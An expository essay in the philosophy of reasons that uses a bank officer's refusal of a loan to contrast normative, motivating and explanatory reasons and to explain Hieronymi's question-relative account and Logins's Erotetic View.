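# Reasons as answers: judging a stated justification by the question it is meant to answer

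## What a reason is, and the kinds of question it can answer

A reason is something a person can cite to support or explain a belief, a decision, an action or an event. Philosophers used to write mostly about reason in the singular, the faculty whose powers Hume and Kant disagreed about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), over the past sixty years or so their attention has moved to reasons in the plural, the particular considerations that guide or justify what people do. *Stage Setting* (Logins 2022) divides this history into three episodes. In the mid-twentieth century, Wittgenstein's followers argued that explaining an action by reasons is different from explaining an event by its causes. Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. From the 1990s, Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and others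 turned to reasons understood as facts that speak in favour of an action or an attitude.

One proposal in this literature is that a reason is always relative to some question. If so, the same true statement can be a good reason in reply to one question and no reason in reply to another.

### One sentence, five questions

Suppose Mira applies to her bank for a loan. The officer refuses, saying that her monthly income is below the bank's minimum. This is true, but Mira's brother, who earns exactly the same amount, asked the same bank for the same loan and got it.

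The officer's sentence is a *stated justification*: what a speaker or an institution offers in words as support for a belief, decision or action. Five questions somebody might ask about the case:

- Will Mira repay?
- Why should the bank refuse her?
- Why did the officer refuse her?
- Why her and not her brother, who earns the same?
- Would it be useful for the officer to believe that she will default?

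The sentence best answers the question of why the bank should refuse Mira. A bank that requires a minimum income seems to have a reason to turn away anyone below it, although someone who thinks the minimum is foolish will want further justification. The sentence helps only a little with the question of whether she will repay. A low income probably makes default more likely, but her debts, her savings and the size of the loan matter too, so nobody should decide that question on income alone.

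Why the officer refused her is a harder question. If the officer turned her down because of the figure, the sentence answers it correctly. But the officer may have disliked Mira's accent and looked for a figure afterwards to justify refusing her. Her income would still be below the minimum, so the sentence would still be true, but it wouldn't explain why the officer refused her.

As a reply to the question about her brother it is useless, since brother and sister have the same income and something else must have made the difference. It is hardly better on whether believing in her default would be useful to the officer. What would help there is to learn, say, that the bank pays bonuses for gloomy forecasts, or that the officer sleeps better after refusing people she expects to default. (There is a detour: true beliefs are often useful to have, and the low income is slight evidence that this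 one is true.)

Mira's income is the same in every case, and so is the truth of what the officer said about it.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The income figure is not a reason for anything on its own. Pamela Hieronymi (2005) illustrates this in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* with the fact that her office is on the third floor. That fact might be a reason to take the elevator, the reason the room is warm, the reason her students stay away, or a reason for her to feel guilty. A *consideration* is a fact or supposed fact that can serve as a reason once it stands in the right relation to something. Most philosophers who write about action distinguish at least two roles that considerations can play, and many distinguish three.

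A *normative reason* is a consideration that supports believing or doing something, whether or not it motivates anyone. Reasons vary in strength, and there can be reasons both for and against the same thing. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason defeats the other. Similarly, Mira's low income may count against lending to her, while her fifteen years of paying rent on time count in favour.

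A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which someone in fact believed or acted. It can be a poor one, and on many accounts it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so even if infidelity could ever favour murder, nothing favoured it here. Her supposed infidelity is still the consideration he acted on.

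An *explanatory reason* is whatever explains why something is so, including causes the agent never thought about. The fact that Othello believed Desdemona unfaithful explains why he killed her. That fact is about his mind, whereas he was brooding over her conduct. An explanatory reason can be even further from what the agent has in mind. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, imagines Fred, who gives a lot of money to charity. He may give because he is generous, but he does not see his own generosity as counting in favour of giving. Many explanatory reasons involve no agent at all, as when an engine fails because of faulty construction.

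Often one consideration both favours an action and explains why someone took it. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity may favour the tax and also explain why a finance minister introduced it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity would still favour the tax, but it would not be her reason for introducing it.

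Terminology varies across the literature. Scanlon calls the consideration a person acts on an "operative reason". Michael Smith reserves "motivating reason" for the psychological facts that explain an action, so in his usage Othello's motivating reason would be his believing that Desdemona was unfaithful, not the infidelity itself. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, recommends using "reason for action" for all three roles, on the ground that withholding the term from any of them is likely to cause confusion.

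Philosophers also disagree about whether a single concept underlies all three functions of reasons. Alvarez thinks so, in a sense: a reason is never justifying or explanatory in itself, only relative to the role it plays in a particular case. In her example, a patient named Jess has an operation tomorrow. A nurse cites the operation to show Jess that she ought to fast, and Jess later cites the same reason to a friend to explain why she is fasting and can't come to dinner. *Explaining Reasons* goes further and takes "reason" to mean "explanation why" everywhere, so that a normative reason for an action is an explanation of why the action would be good in some way. *Are Reasons Like Shampoo* instead defends a pluralism on which no single thing could perform all three functions. Whichever view is right, different reasons can fill these roles in actual cases, so "what was the reason?" is an ambiguous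 question to ask about Mira's loan.

### Justifying a refusal and explaining it

Justifying an action means showing that it was right, or at least that there was a real consideration in its favor, while explaining it means showing why it happened. People confuse the two because a single remark often does both, and because "the reason" can introduce either.

A reason can explain an action without justifying it. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action*, describes a character called Galahad who is doing something wholly pointless, which he mistakes for an effective means to his own indefensible ends. His false beliefs and crazy desires explain what he is doing, but nothing justifies it. Similarly, if Mira's officer had misread a payslip and refused an applicant whose income was ample, the misreading would explain the refusal but would not count in its favour.

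A reason can also justify an action without explaining it. A review of Scanlon in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a driver who turns the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The reason to turn the wheel exists whether or not he turns it, but it helps explain what he did only if he recognises it and that recognition moves him. Likewise, the officer who disliked Mira's accent may have had a good reason in the file to refuse her but acted on something else.

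Logins gives a harder case of this sort. A recruiter picks candidate A and sincerely gives as the reason that A has every skill the job requires. Candidate B is equally skilled, and an implicit bias against B accounts for the choice. Logins suggests that A's skills then arguably don't explain the choice, even partly, although they are the consideration on which the recruiter acted. One could object that without those skills A would presumably never have been considered. But the skills certainly don't explain why A got the job *and B did not*, any more than Mira's income explains why the bank treated her differently from her brother.

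### Questions, answers and presuppositions

Logicians and linguists treat a question as something more abstract than a sentence with a question mark. A common starting point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* credits to the logician C. L. Hamblin, is that a question sets up a choice among propositions, namely the ones that count as answers to it. On this view the meaning of a question just is its set of possible answers:

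*Will Mira repay?* = {Mira will repay; Mira will not repay}

This is a *whether-question*, which asks if something is true or is to be done and leaves the answer open. Some whether-questions offer more than two options. "Does Jones live in Italy, Spain, or Germany?" offers three on its most natural reading.

The officer's sentence is not in Mira's set. That her income is below the minimum is neither of the two possible answers to whether she will repay, and what it does is *bear on* the question, meaning that it is relevant to which answer one should give. It can bear on the question without settling it. *Why-questions* behave differently, because there the reason turns up inside the answer. The possible answers to "Why did the officer refuse her?" are propositions such as "The officer refused her because her income is below the minimum" or "The officer refused her because of her accent",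 and no one could list them all. In practice people utter only the part after "because" and leave the listener to supply the rest. This is how the officer can speak the truth and still answer wrongly: the short sentence is true and the long one, which is the actual answer, may be false. (A bare "why?" can also be a request for an argument that the refusal was right, which calls for a different long sentence.)

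Theories disagree about what belongs in the set of possible answers. Someone asked who is coming to dinner might reply "Paul", "only Paul and Nina", "some girls from my class" or "I don't know". Hamblin's theory admits only the first. A later theory by Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof requires the complete true list, and a more recent one, inquisitive semantics, counts anything that resolves the issue the question raises. On all three theories, some responses are not answers. The logician Wiśniewski warns against identifying answers with replies, and the officer who responds to the question about the brother by repeating Mira's income has given a reply but not an answer.

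Questions also have *presuppositions*, which must be true for the question to have a correct direct answer. A direct answer is one that, in Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's words, "completely, but just completely, answers the question". "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. If it didn't, "yes" and "no" are both wrong, and the right reply is that there was no meeting. Belnap and Steel call this a corrective answer, and most theorists follow them in not counting it as a direct answer.

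"Why her and not her brother?" presupposes that the bank lent to the brother. If it had turned him away as well, no fact about Mira could have answered the question, and the officer should have replied, "We refused him too." "Why did the officer refuse her?" can fail in the same way, if the branch manager made the decision and the officer only told her about it.

### Two accounts of what a reason is

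Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the usual source for the common account of normative reasons. On this account, a reason for something is "a consideration that counts in favor of it" (quoted in McHugh 2024, *On the Nature of Reasons*). The "something" can be an action or an attitude such as a belief, an intention or a fear. When Scanlon asks how a consideration counts in favour of something, his only answer is that it provides a reason for it, so he takes the idea of a reason as basic and does not analyse it. His later book keeps the formula, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Dancy, Parfit and Joseph Raz also hold versions of it.

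Others think more can be said about what a reason is. John Broome analyses a reason for an action as a consideration that plays the "for" part in a weighing explanation of whether one ought to do it. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star hold that a reason to act is evidence that one ought to act. Mark Schroeder ties reasons to what would help a person get something they desire.

The common account is not meant to cover explanatory reasons. In McHugh's example, rising fossil fuel emissions may be the reason why there are more forest fires, but nobody would say that the emissions count in favour of having more. Scanlon distinguishes these two uses of the word "reason".

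Philosophers in this tradition already treat being a reason as a relation with several places. In John Skorupski's version, which has no place for a question, the fact that *p* gives a person *x* a reason of degree *d* at time *t* to do *φ*. In Mira's case, *p* is that her income falls short, *x* is the officer, *φ* is refusing the loan, and *d* is however much weight the shortfall deserves.

On Hieronymi's rival view, a reason is "a consideration that bears on a question", and it connects with actions and attitudes only through that question. Normative reasons for refusing Mira are then considerations that bear on whether to refuse her, and explanatory reasons are considerations that answer why the refusal happened. The word "reason" does not need a separate sense for each.

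The choice makes a practical difference to how we judge stated justifications, at least to the order of the steps. Someone who follows Scanlon first asks which action or attitude the officer's sentence is supposed to favour, and then whether it does. The obvious candidate is refusing the loan, and the low income does seem to favour that. The sentence's failure to explain the officer's conduct then doesn't count against it as a reason for refusing. The brother's case can be treated similarly, since the shared income does not favour treating the two of them differently.

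On the question-relative view, asking whether something is a good reason is incomplete until someone specifies the question the reason is meant to answer. Once that question is fixed, Hieronymi allows for three kinds of mistake. The speaker may have the facts wrong, as when the officer misreads the payslip. The consideration may be true but not bear on the question, or it may bear on the question without settling it, as income bears on whether a borrower will repay. Checking the facts catches only the first kind. So when Mira asks why the bank refused her and not her brother, and the officer repeats that her income is below the minimum, she can agree and still object that the officer has given her no reason that answers her question.

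## Reasons as considerations that bear on a question

Hieronymi arrived at her definition through a problem with the common account of a reason as whatever counts in favour of an action or attitude. Two different kinds of consideration can count in favour of a belief, but only one seems to be a proper reason for holding it. Philosophers call the task of telling them apart the *wrong-kind-of-reason problem*. Hieronymi thinks we can solve it by asking which question each consideration bears on.

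### The butler

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi agrees with Scanlon that a fact becomes a reason only through its relation to something, but she disagrees with him about what that something is.

Suppose there has been a murder and you suspect the butler. He wanted revenge, which is a reason to believe he did it. A mob is also threatening to kill you unless you testify convincingly against him. You are a terrible liar, so you will survive only if you actually believe he is guilty. The threat also counts rather strongly in favour of believing it, but has nothing to do with whether he killed anyone.

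Reasons for other attitudes have the same ambiguity. A government might think it useful to intend to retaliate against an attack, because the intention deters attackers, without thinking it should retaliate if attacked. A player might want to win tonight because the team needs the win to reach the championships, or because her teammates would be offended if she didn't want to.

Hieronymi accepts the obvious response that the mob's threat is only a reason to *want* to believe the butler guilty, not a reason to believe it, but she doesn't see how anyone can get that verdict out of the phrase "counts in favour". If supposing something would advance an argument, that is a perfectly good reason to suppose it. So if reasons are just considerations in favour, the fact that believing something would advance your career ought to be an equally good reason to believe it. Adding that such a belief would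 be unjustified or irrational doesn't help. A belief that saves your life is justified in one sense, and to say why this is the wrong sense you would already need to know which reasons are of the wrong kind.

Her alternative starts from the idea that a reason is an item in a piece of reasoning. Reasoning, unlike a mere series of thoughts, is directed at a conclusion, and people need it when the conclusion is unknown or in doubt. So a consideration becomes a reason by bearing on a question. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, while the mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did.

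This separates the two considerations but doesn't yet establish which is the right kind of reason for the belief. For that, Hieronymi needs one more premise, about what happens when a person settles each question. If the evidence convinces you that the butler did it, you already believe that he did it. If the mob convinces you that it would be good to believe he did it, you believe that it would be good to believe this, but you may still think he is innocent. You might wish you could think otherwise, or look for a way to make yourself believe he did it.

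A *constitutive reason* for an attitude, the right kind of reason, is a consideration that bears, or that the person takes to bear, on a question, where settling that question amounts to forming the attitude. An *extrinsic reason*, the wrong kind, counts in favour of the attitude without bearing on that question, usually by showing that the attitude would be good to have. The mob's threat is an extrinsic reason for believing the butler guilty, but a constitutive reason for believing that it would be good to believe him guilty.

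(The word "constitutive" is slightly misleading, as Hieronymi admits. The evidence is not a part of the belief, and you can forget the evidence and keep the belief. It is the settling of the question that constitutes believing.)

Belief and intention are the easy cases because each goes with one obvious question. For belief, it is whether something is so, and for intention, whether to do something. Resentment is harder. Hieronymi has suggested that to resent someone is to have settled several questions, about whether he did you wrong, about his standing and your own, and about whether the wrong still matters. Your resentment loses its basis if you discover that he didn't do it. Discovering that resentment is bad for you gives you a reason to get rid of it, perhaps with drugs, but you can't forgive him for that reason.

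### Why the topic of the reason is not the test

Other philosophers had already noticed the ambiguity. Parfit distinguished "object-given" from "state-given" reasons, and Christian Piller distinguished "content-related" from "attitude-related" ones. In both cases, the first kind of reason concerns what the attitude is about, and the second concerns the attitude itself. Hieronymi argues that these distinctions sort the cases wrongly, although her own looks like the same one.

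One trouble is that the two kinds of reason can overlap. Evidence for a belief can also count as showing that the belief is good to have, because true beliefs are useful. Overlap in the other direction is rarer, but she gives an example. You are interviewing people to run your propaganda campaign, and you notice that one candidate has got you thinking how good it would be to believe that she is the best person for the job. The belief's appeal is a fact about the belief, but it is also decent evidence that the candidate is good at propaganda. It therefore bears on whether she is the best person for the job, which makes it a reason of the right kind.

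Some reasons concern the object of an attitude and are still of the wrong kind. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen imagine a demon who will punish you unless you admire him for his determination to punish you. That determination is a property of the demon, the object of the admiration, but it hardly shows that he is admirable. So Hieronymi asks what attitude you would have formed by finding the reason sufficient, rather than what the reason is about.

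Being the right kind of reason is also different from being a good reason. Hieronymi (2013), in *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, compares two reasons for believing that things will go well today. The first, that she is a Capricorn, is a terrible reason, but someone who relies on it is at least trying to work out how the day will go. The second, that she will feel better if she believes it, is quite a good reason, about as good as a reason for taking an aspirin, but it is of the wrong kind.

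A reason of the right kind can still go wrong in the three ways Hieronymi allows for. It may be false, as when the butler never wanted revenge. It may be irrelevant, as when you treat his star sign as evidence against him. Or it may be insufficient, as when he did want revenge but so did the cook and the victim's nephew. Hieronymi adds that each of these mistakes can be reasonable or unreasonable. Her distinction doesn't help anyone detect them, because it identifies the question and people can still disagree about what bears on it.

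The difference between bad reasons and reasons of the wrong kind affects how one should argue. Suppose Mira's loan officer takes her accent as evidence that she will default. He has a bad reason of the right kind, and the way to answer him is to show that accents don't predict defaults. If he has instead talked himself into the belief because the bank pays bonuses for pessimistic forecasts, his reason is of the wrong kind. Studies of accents or bonuses would not answer him, because he has offered nothing that bears on whether she will repay.

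### Explaining an action by the question the agent settled

Hieronymi's *Reasons for Action* (2011) applies the same idea to explanation. Erin leaves a room because she thinks the meeting is over, but it is still going on. Like Othello, she acted on a false consideration. Most philosophers agree that a falsehood can't explain an actual event, though Jonathan Dancy accepts that it can. The natural solution, which people associate with Davidson, is to explain her action by citing her belief instead.

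The problem with this repair is that the explanation would seem to work equally well whether or not the meeting had ended. Davidson also found a counterexample to his own view, which Hieronymi (2019) retells in *Reasoning First*. A climber wants to be safe and believes that he would be safe if he let go of the rope holding his partner. The belief and the desire unnerve him so much that he drops the rope by accident. They cause him to drop it, but he doesn't drop it *for* that reason.

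In Hieronymi's own formula, we explain an action done for a reason by saying that the agent settled the question of whether to do it on the basis of certain considerations, formed an intention in settling it, and carried the intention out. The onlooker asks why Erin left, which is a different question from the one Erin asked herself, whether to leave. The answer to the onlooker's question describes how Erin settled hers, so it can be true even though the consideration she relied on was false. The climber's case does not fit the formula, because he never decided to let go.

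She calls the account "embarrassingly simple" and concedes that it may be more of an analysis than an explanation. It is a bit like saying that a baseball team won because it scored more runs, which is true but leaves out how it did so. Her defence is that any fuller explanation of the win has to fill in that form, and that the same holds for actions. This seems right, and it is useful for the loan. The income figure explains the officer's refusal in the way he wants it to only if he used it to settle whether to refuse Mira. But the account doesn't give us a way to find out whether he did.

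The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly places Hieronymi with Dancy among those who hold that normative and motivating reasons differ only in their role. On her view, a consideration can in fact bear on whether to leave, and Erin can use it in deciding whether to leave. When Erin is wrong, a consideration can have one of these roles without the other, but both roles concern the same question.

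The 2013 paper defends this view against a counterexample from Mark Schroeder. You are deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The trip is worth making only if you are more than 80% sure that your brother will be there, and you are now exactly 80% sure. He will call later today, so it makes sense to wait. But your spouse needs to plan around the car and asks you to decide now. That request looks like a respectable reason to make up your mind, without the strangeness of the mob's threat. Yet it doesn't bear on whether to drive, since your spouse doesn't care which way you decide. Schroeder concludes that Hieronymi misclassifies a reason of the right kind as one of the wrong kind.

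Her answer is that you face two decisions, whether to drive and whether to get that decision made now. Your spouse's request is a reason to get it made now, but not a reason for which you then decide to stay or go. In support, she notes that people often resolve to make up their minds and then find that they can't. The request does change the problem in one respect. Without it, if you decided now, you would decide to stay home while 80% confident that the call would give you reason to change your mind, so your plan would hardly be settled. Once your spouse is relying on your decision, you have a new reason to stick to it, so you can settle the matter on the information you have.

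One might defend this distinction by pointing out that we draw it in ordinary life. If Mira asks why the bank refused her application and the officer says that applications had to be decided by Friday, he has explained why the bank decided when it did, but he hasn't given a reason for refusing her.

### Does "bearing on" need an explanation?

Scanlon leaves "counts in favour of" unanalysed, and Hieronymi seems to do much the same with "bears on". If this is a problem for Scanlon's account, Hieronymi's may only have moved the problem to a different relation.

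Hieronymi replies that only local explanations are available. The butler's ready access to the house bears on whether he is guilty because of where the murder happened and what someone would have needed to commit it. That explanation takes other relations of bearing for granted, but those can be explained in the same way. She doesn't think there is a further question about bearing in general. She also denies that a person must have a view about bearing in order to reason. To take a consideration to bear on a question is to use it in answering the question, and someone can do this without any beliefs about relations between considerations and questions.

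The reply works about as well for Scanlon, who can also explain case by case why a fact favours an action and decline to say anything more general. So Hieronymi has no advantage over him in explaining the basic relation. Her advantage, if she has one, is that her relation includes a question, and the butler case shows that we sometimes need the question to tell two reasons apart.

She mentions a complication in a footnote: the reasons why-questions ask for are part of the answer. If extreme heat made an engine fail, the heat seems to *be* the answer to why it failed, whereas a temperature reading from that morning would only bear on the question. So a definition meant to cover all reasons probably has to say "bears on or answers".

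### Ordinary actions

Settling whether to cook dinner gives you an intention, which you still have to carry out. Since settling a question never amounts to acting, there are no constitutive reasons for ordinary actions, and so no extrinsic ones to contrast with them. Anything that counts in favour of cooking dinner bears on whether to cook it. The same goes for a few states of mind that resemble actions, such as imagining something or supposing it for the sake of argument.

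People often complain about the wrong kind of reason for actions, and Hieronymi accepts that such complaints can be apt. A chess player might make a weak move so that the game ends and everyone can go home, which is a reason external to the practice of chess. A judge might rule for the side whose lawyer she likes, which is a reason her role excludes. But Hieronymi sees no grounds for assuming that these are further instances of the difference between evidence and benefits, and she thinks they will need their own accounts.

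That is a fair reply to the charge that her distinction fails, but it limits what the distinction can do. Suppose the officer gets a bonus for every applicant he turns away. The bonus bears on whether to refuse Mira, at least as he sees it, and he can refuse her for that reason without difficulty. The contrast between constitutive and extrinsic reasons gives us no grounds to criticize him. To object, we have to appeal to his job. The bank asked him to decide whether Mira meets its lending criteria, and his bonus doesn't bear on that. Our objection still depends on a question, but the question comes from the bank, not from the nature of refusing.

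### Benefits as reasons for belief

Pragmatists about belief hold that the benefits of believing something can be genuine reasons to believe it. For them, if believing the butler guilty will save your life, you have an excellent reason to believe it. Hieronymi reports Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's version of the challenge: we have reasons for actions when the actions are useful, so "why shouldn't we have reasons for attitudes in comparable circumstances?"

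By Hieronymi's definition, the mob's threat is a reason, because it bears on a question, and it does count in favour of the belief. She even allows that it can justify the belief in a sense, in the way that a long drive tomorrow might justify being asleep by ten. You can't fall asleep by finding that reason convincing. It justifies doing things that will get you to sleep, and we then speak loosely of its justifying the sleep. Philip Pettit objected that sometimes a belief would be good to have but there is no way to bring it about, so there seems to be no activity for the benefit to justify. Hieronymi is inclined to say that the benefit would justify bringing the belief about if that were possible.

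This rests on an argument that nobody can believe something directly for the sake of a benefit. To believe that the butler did it is to have settled whether he did it. If you settle a question for a reason, you have used that reason in answering it, and so taken it to bear on the question. You don't take the mob's threat to bear on whether the butler did it, so the threat can't be your reason for settling that question. She presents this as a conceptual point, so more willpower wouldn't help. The same holds for intentions. If your partner is unhappy that you don't intend to marry, you might be glad to have the intention as long as you didn't have to go through with the wedding, but you can intend to marry only by deciding to.

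A pragmatist can accept all of this and still ask why a reason has to be something a person can respond to directly. *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?* (Paakkunainen 2017) discusses a helpful case from Schroeder. Nate hates parties, except for successful surprise parties in his honour. One is waiting for him at home, which seems to be a reason for him to go home, but he can't act on it because knowing about the party would ruin the surprise. If Nate can have a reason to go home that he can't act on, perhaps there can also be reasons for belief on which nobody can base a belief. Paakkunainen, however, argues that reasons for action must be considerations that good deliberation could take into account, since otherwise we couldn't understand what makes them normative.

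Both sides of the dispute agree that the threat gives you an excellent reason to get yourself to believe that the butler is guilty, and that it is no evidence against him. They disagree only over whether to call it a reason *for the belief*, and it is hard to see what would settle that apart from one's general theory of reasons. When somebody states a justification, though, we can usually settle the matter by looking at the question it is meant to answer. If a jury wants to know whether the butler did it and a witness answers that she had to believe it to stay alive, her answer explains her belief but gives the jury no evidence about the butler.

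### Premises that are not reasons

If reasons are items in reasoning, we might define normative reasons as the premises of *good* reasoning. Logins surveys versions of this idea in a chapter called *The Reasoning View*. In Jonathan Way's version, a fact is a reason for you to do something when, and because, there is a good pattern of reasoning from believing that fact, perhaps along with other correct attitudes you have, to doing it. You needn't actually go through the reasoning.

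"Correct" reasoning has to mean more than reasoning well from end to means. Imagine a villain who wants to end human life and truly believes that starting a nuclear war is the only way to do it. His reasoning is impeccable as far as it goes, but nobody wants to say that he has a reason to start the war. Conor McHugh and Way exclude the case by requiring that the attitudes one reasons from be fitting, which the villain's desire to end human life is not.

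Eva Schmidt, in *Where reasons and reasoning come apart* (2020), argues that some premises of good reasoning are not reasons for what the reasoning leads to. Peter always gives his husband Bob roses on their wedding anniversary. This year he wakes up with a hangover and no idea of the date, and finds himself intending to go to the florist's. He would never go there for any other purpose, so he infers that today must be the anniversary. He therefore decides to give Bob roses, and does. Each step is sensible, but Peter's intention to go to the florist's doesn't count in favour of giving Bob the roses. If anything, giving Bob the roses counts in favour of going to the florist's, since the trip has no other point.

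Schmidt supports this with a case in which the only roses on sale come from farms where underpaid workers grow them in horrible conditions. Peter can weigh those conditions against how happy the roses would make Bob. But it would be absurd for him to think that, despite the conditions, at least his intention to go to the florist's counts in favor of buying them.

Her other case concerns only what to believe. Haya considers forecasts from two equally reliable websites, one that there will be a white Christmas and one that there won't, and suspends judgment, as she should. Both forecasts are premises of her reasoning, so on Way's definition each is a reason to suspend judgment. But each is a reason to believe what it predicts.

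An obvious response to Peter's case is to split his reasoning into two parts, working out what day it is and then deciding what to do, so that his intention to go to the florist's belongs only to the first. Schmidt replies that splitting reasoning at every intermediate conclusion would exclude real reasons. Suppose Bob has promised Peter a cake and there is no flour in the house. The promise is surely a reason for Bob to buy flour, but he has to conclude that he ought to bake before he can conclude that he ought to buy flour. One could instead split reasoning only where it moves from facts to action. Schmidt doubts that anyone can draw that line cleanly, and it wouldn't help with Haya's case, because all her reasoning is about the weather.

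A defender might say instead that in Haya's case the two forecasts *together* are the reason to suspend judgment. Schmidt therefore changes the example so that Haya has seen only one website, which puts the chance of a white Christmas at 60%. This evidence is too weak to justify believing it will snow, and she rightly suspends judgment. She now has only one premise, and it still favours believing it will snow.

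A last defence is that to be a reason is just to guide people to the right response. Schmidt replies that a signpost can guide her to Larissa, but her business there is what speaks in favour of going.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Hieronymi. Schmidt lists her among the defenders of the reasoning view, while Logins says that she comes very close to it but can be read differently. A critic might say that the white Christmas case seems easier for her, and her 2013 text supports this. Hieronymi says that before your brother calls about Los Angeles, you find the information insufficient to settle whether to drive, and *as a result* you have no intention either way. She can describe Haya in the same terms. Both forecasts bear on whether it will snow, but they don't settle it, and Haya ends up with no belief either way. Neither forecast has to be a reason for suspending judgment. Hieronymi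 would still have to explain what Haya is doing when she gives "the evidence is balanced" as her reason. Perhaps it bears on a different question, whether the evidence is good enough to go on.

Peter's case is more awkward for Hieronymi's view. His intention bears on whether today is the anniversary, which bears on whether to give Bob roses, so his intention seems to bear positively on that second question too. Schmidt points out that even on Hieronymi's view, what bears positively on a question must in some sense count in favour of answering yes. Hieronymi could reply that the intention is relevant to what Peter should do, but only as evidence of the date, and that it adds nothing once he has looked at a calendar. That fits the failed weighing test, since Peter can't weigh his intention against conditions on the farms but could weigh it against a diary entry that puts the anniversary next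 week.

This means that "bears on whether to do it" is too broad a definition of a normative reason. Paakkunainen gives another sort of example. Your ability to keep a promise is worth noticing when you deliberate, and it may determine what you do, but it is a condition for other things to be reasons to keep the promise rather than a reason itself.

Clues also appear in the justifications that officials give. Suppose the bank puts a red stamp on the file of every applicant who fails its income test. The officer sees the stamp on Mira's file and refuses her, and his reasoning is good. The stamp is an excellent answer if she asks how he knows that she failed the test, but if she asks why the bank should refuse her, his answer should refer to her income.

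## Two meanings of "why": asking for an argument and asking for an explanation

Someone who doubts that the bank should refuse Mira and someone who already agrees that it should might both ask, "Why should the bank refuse her?" The red stamp on her file might convince the first person, but it wouldn't explain to the second what makes the refusal right.

Logicians have long known that "why" can ask either for proof that something is so or for its cause. The usual source is the logician Richard Whately. In *Elements of Logic* (1831), he thought that ambiguous words could mislead even people who knew both senses. For example, everyone knows that "old" can mean either long-lived or long past, yet people defer to "old times" as they would to the experience of old men, even though the world was younger then. Whately was also suspicious of "necessary". Every criminal thinks his crime is necessary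 for something he wants, so a plea of necessity will excuse anything unless we ask what the act was necessary *for*.

In *New Proposal* (2022), Artūrs Logins applies the distinction between proof and cause to the question "Why are dolphins not fish?" A pupil who accepts that they aren't may want an explanation of how swimming mammals evolved, while one who doesn't believe it needs an argument, for example that dolphins are not cold-blooded, or that biologists have shown they aren't fish. The biologists' findings don't explain why dolphins aren't fish, because this was already true before there were any biologists.

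Arguments and explanations also differ in how irrelevant additions affect them. Following the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, Logins points out that a sound argument stays sound if you add an irrelevant true premise. But an explanation of why dolphins are not fish gets worse if you add that seven is a prime number.

### The Erotetic View

"Erotetic" means "having to do with questions". On Logins's Erotetic View, a reason to do something is an appropriate answer to the question "Why do it?", and because that question has two readings, there are two kinds of reason. Let *F* stand for an action or an attitude, such as jumping, believing or fearing. Then *p* is a reason for a person *S* to *F* just in case *p* is either

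(a) the content, or part of the content, of an appropriate answer to "Why ought *S* to *F*?" when that question asks for an explanation; or

When "Why ought *S* to *F*?" asks for an argument, a reason for *S* to *F* is the content of an appropriate premise in a good argument that answers it.

Considerations that meet condition (a) are *normative explanatory reasons*, and those that meet (b) are *normative reasoning reasons*. A normative explanatory reason has to explain why the officer *ought* to refuse Mira. His dislike of her accent may explain why he *did* refuse her, but that doesn't make it a normative explanatory reason.

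If you ask for an explanation of why *S* ought to *F*, you assume that she ought to, since nobody can explain what isn't so. You don't assume this if you ask for an argument. On this view, questions and answers are abstract patterns rather than events in a conversation, so there can be a reason even if nobody asks for one. If a child is drowning in the pond beside you and you haven't noticed, you still have a reason to jump in, because "a child is drowning" would be an appropriate answer if someone asked why you ought to.

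Logins adopts Hieronymi's idea that reasons relate to questions but drops her claim that a reason is always an item in a piece of reasoning. This lets him partly agree with both the reasoning view and accounts like Broome's, which define reasons through explanation. He thinks the defenders of each have mistaken one meaning of "why" for the only one.

### Soup, soldiers and rain

Logins is giving his children soup for dinner, and they ask why they should eat it. If they accept that they should, the explanation is that he is in charge of dinner and chose and bought soup for tonight. That soup is healthy doesn't explain why they ought to eat it, since kale is healthy too. But if the children dispute that they should eat it, telling them that he bought it won't support his case, and he does better to say that it is good for them. So his buying the soup is a normative explanatory reason for them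 to eat it, and its healthiness is a normative reasoning reason.

Soldiers might ask why they should go north. If they already accept that they should, the explanation may be that the general ordered it. If they doubt it, and especially if they doubt the general's authority, they need to hear that going north will surprise the enemy and put their own army in a better position to win.

In his example about belief, someone asks "Why believe that it is raining?" If they already accept that you ought to believe it, they are asking for an explanation, and an appropriate one may simply be that it *is* raining, provided that truth or knowledge is the standard that beliefs have to meet. If they doubt that you ought to believe it, they are asking for an argument. "It is raining" would then assume what is in dispute, so you should mention the drops you can see through the window. The fact that it is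 raining is therefore a reason to believe that it is raining only when the question asks for an explanation.

The same fact often serves both purposes. If you promised to go to a party, your promise can explain why you ought to go and also serve as a premise in an argument that you should. The examples are meant to show only that a fact can serve one purpose without serving the other.

### What counts as an appropriate answer

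The word "appropriate" is important in the definition. Being able to meet a friend for lunch, like being able to keep a promise, is a good premise in an argument for doing so but not usually a reason to do it. Logins argues that the Erotetic View gets this right because someone who doubts that you should go to lunch will not change her mind on hearing that you can.

There are exceptions. Suppose several of you promised to meet this friend and everyone else has fallen ill. Their illness excuses them, so "I am still able to go" now bears on why *you* should go, and it may well be a reason.

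Logins doesn't think the reasoning view can be defended by saying that good reasoning also depends on context and that, in ordinary contexts, the premise about ability doesn't belong in it. Other things being equal, adding a true premise doesn't spoil a good argument, so it is hard to see why this one should be left out. The premise can still be a poor answer to a question, because whether an answer is appropriate depends on what the person asking wants to know.

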